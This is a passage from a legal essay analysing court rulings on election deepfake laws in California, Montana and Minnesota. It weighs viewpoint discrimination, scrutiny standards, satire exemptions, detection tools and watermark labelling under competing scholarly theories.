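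The law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. Stewart and Littau describe a helpful fake from 2024, an invented picture of Donald Trump with his arms around a group of Black women, which the radio host Mark Kaye shared. On the court's reading, AB 2839 would not have punished flattering fakes like this one, however many voters they misled.

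Mendez also refused to treat the law as a version of defamation or fraud law, because it required only a likelihood of harm and no proof that anyone had relied on the fake or been injured. He therefore applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections but found that it had not used the least restrictive means. He also held the law unconstitutionally vague.

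Blitz's article predates the Harris video, and Breyer's opinion predates deepfakes, so applying their tests to this case takes some inference. Whether Harris spoke the words is easy to check, which favors intermediate scrutiny under Breyer's approach, although he also warned that prosecuting political falsehoods is especially dangerous. AB 2839 would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, because it let any recipient sue without proof that the video had fooled anyone, and the label it required would have spoiled the parody.

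Under Blitz's scheme, the video looks most like open fiction, since few people would believe that a candidate had called herself a diversity hire. But someone who saw only Musk's post might have thought it was a real recording of Harris, so a court could also consider it a mixed case. California would lose either way, because a law that covers only damaging fakes is not viewpoint-neutral.

The approaches differ more over a better-drafted law. If California required a small label on every realistic fake recording of a candidate, flattering or not, Blitz would apply intermediate scrutiny and probably uphold the law. Mendez's reasoning points toward strict scrutiny, because the law would still single out a topic. Extending it to fake recordings of anyone would solve that problem, but the law would still depend on whether the content was false. Blitz would reply that authenticity is a fact about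 the recording and not part of the maker's message. *Kohls* is only weak evidence that judges will resist this argument, because AB 2839 had so many other defects.

A companion California law, AB 2655, required online platforms to block or label deceptive election content. A court struck it down because it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the ruling offers little guidance on whether deepfakes are protected speech.

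### Other deepfake laws

Courts have also been skeptical of election deepfake laws outside California. In Montana, a group run by former state lawmaker Dan Bartel mailed doctored images of political figures holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. State law restricted deepfakes in election communications within 60 days of a vote and, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content.

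Judge Susan Watters blocked enforcement of Montana's anti-deepfakes law in September 2026 while the case continues. Ibrahim (2026), in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, reports that the statute covered synthetic media made with intent to injure the reputation of a candidate or party. In the opinion piece *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, Manney (2026) links the injunction to concerns about viewpoint discrimination. The law would fail under Blitz's scheme for the same reason. Requiring a label instead of banning the content does not solve this problem if only critics have to use the label.

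In Minnesota the main dispute so far is about who may sue. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state's attorney general has asked a federal judge to dismiss X Corp.'s challenge to the election deepfake law, arguing that the company faces no credible threat of prosecution. If the judge agrees, the case could end without a ruling on free speech.

Laws against fake sexual images have done better in court. In September 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend one such law in Minnesota. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that the law permits fines against technology companies that enable users to create nude images of real people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge stressed the state's interest in protecting the public from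 the harm such images cause.

The federal Take It Down Act (2025) also covers intimate "digital forgeries," which it defines partly by whether a reasonable person could distinguish them from authentic images. This definition resembles Blitz's idea of a false record. But these laws mainly protect the people shown, who can suffer even when every viewer knows the image is fake. They therefore give little support to a general theory about deceptive evidence.

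### Who decides what is fake

Officials can enforce even a neutral law selectively. Chesney and Citron worry that dislike of unpopular views, combined with doubt about what a deepfake's maker intended, could lead to politicized enforcement. Alito similarly feared that punishing lies about history or science would make the government the arbiter of truth in those fields. Blitz thinks deepfakes are easier to judge, because people with opposite politics can often agree that a supposed Picasso is a forgery, and with good detection tools they could agree that a video is one too.

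But authenticity is not always the only issue. Blitz imagines a deepfake in which a candidate says aloud something the candidate actually wrote on Twitter. Because the words are genuine, deciding whether the recording misleads people could easily become a political judgment. Hasen's rule avoids this by requiring the word "altered" no matter why the recording was altered.

But that rule would also force satirists to label their jokes. Exempting them would require officials to decide what counts as satire, as happened in the Montana case. Ibrahim reports that the state's commissioner of political practices dismissed complaints about Bartel's mailers because they were "humorous or outlandish" enough to be satire. A detection tool could not have made that decision for him. Requiring a small label on all realistic fakes, including satirical ones, would probably leave officials the least discretion,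 though it would burden comedians somewhat.

Even experts now have trouble with deepfakes, which suggests that neutral detection has also become harder since Blitz wrote. He cited tools from 2020 and 2021, including one that looked for inconsistent reflections in people's eyes. This difficulty creates a tension in Blitz's scheme, because a label law is easiest to justify when viewers cannot recognize fakes, but officials can enforce it only if they can recognize the fakes themselves or if other evidence exposes the forgery.

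Stewart and Littau place more hope in watermarks that AI companies embed when a tool creates an image, such as Google's SynthID. Platforms could then label content automatically, without an official judging its politics. But the companies lack a common standard, and people may find ways to remove the watermarks. If viewers trust the labels, they may become less suspicious of unlabeled fakes.

Stewart and Littau do not cite Blitz. They treat deepfakes as false political speech, so they do not answer his argument that fabricated evidence is different. They think the best remedy is usually for other people to expose the fake, as journalists and political opponents did with the Biden robocalls. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out any fakes that went unnoticed. They also cite Matthew Bodi, who argued in 2023 that rebuttal will become very difficult as deepfakes become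 harder to detect.

Stewart and Littau's evidence about enforcement is more troubling for Blitz. Between 2014 and 2016, two federal appeals courts and the highest court of Massachusetts struck down laws against election lies, partly because candidates could use complaints as campaign weapons. Two weeks before the vote, a candidate in the Massachusetts case sought criminal charges over hostile brochures and announced it at a press conference. A neutral definition of a deepfake would not prevent this tactic. Stewart and Littau suggest that laws would fare better if only candidates or an election commission could bring complaints, but that rule would still have allowed the Massachusetts complaint, because a candidate brought it.

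Little evidence so far shows how officials would use such powers. Stewart and Littau found no reported prosecutions or lawsuits under the Texas and California election deepfake laws in the four years after the states passed them in 2019. Blitz notes that courts usually wait for evidence that officials have abused a neutral law before striking it down on that ground, but in an election that evidence may not emerge until after the vote.
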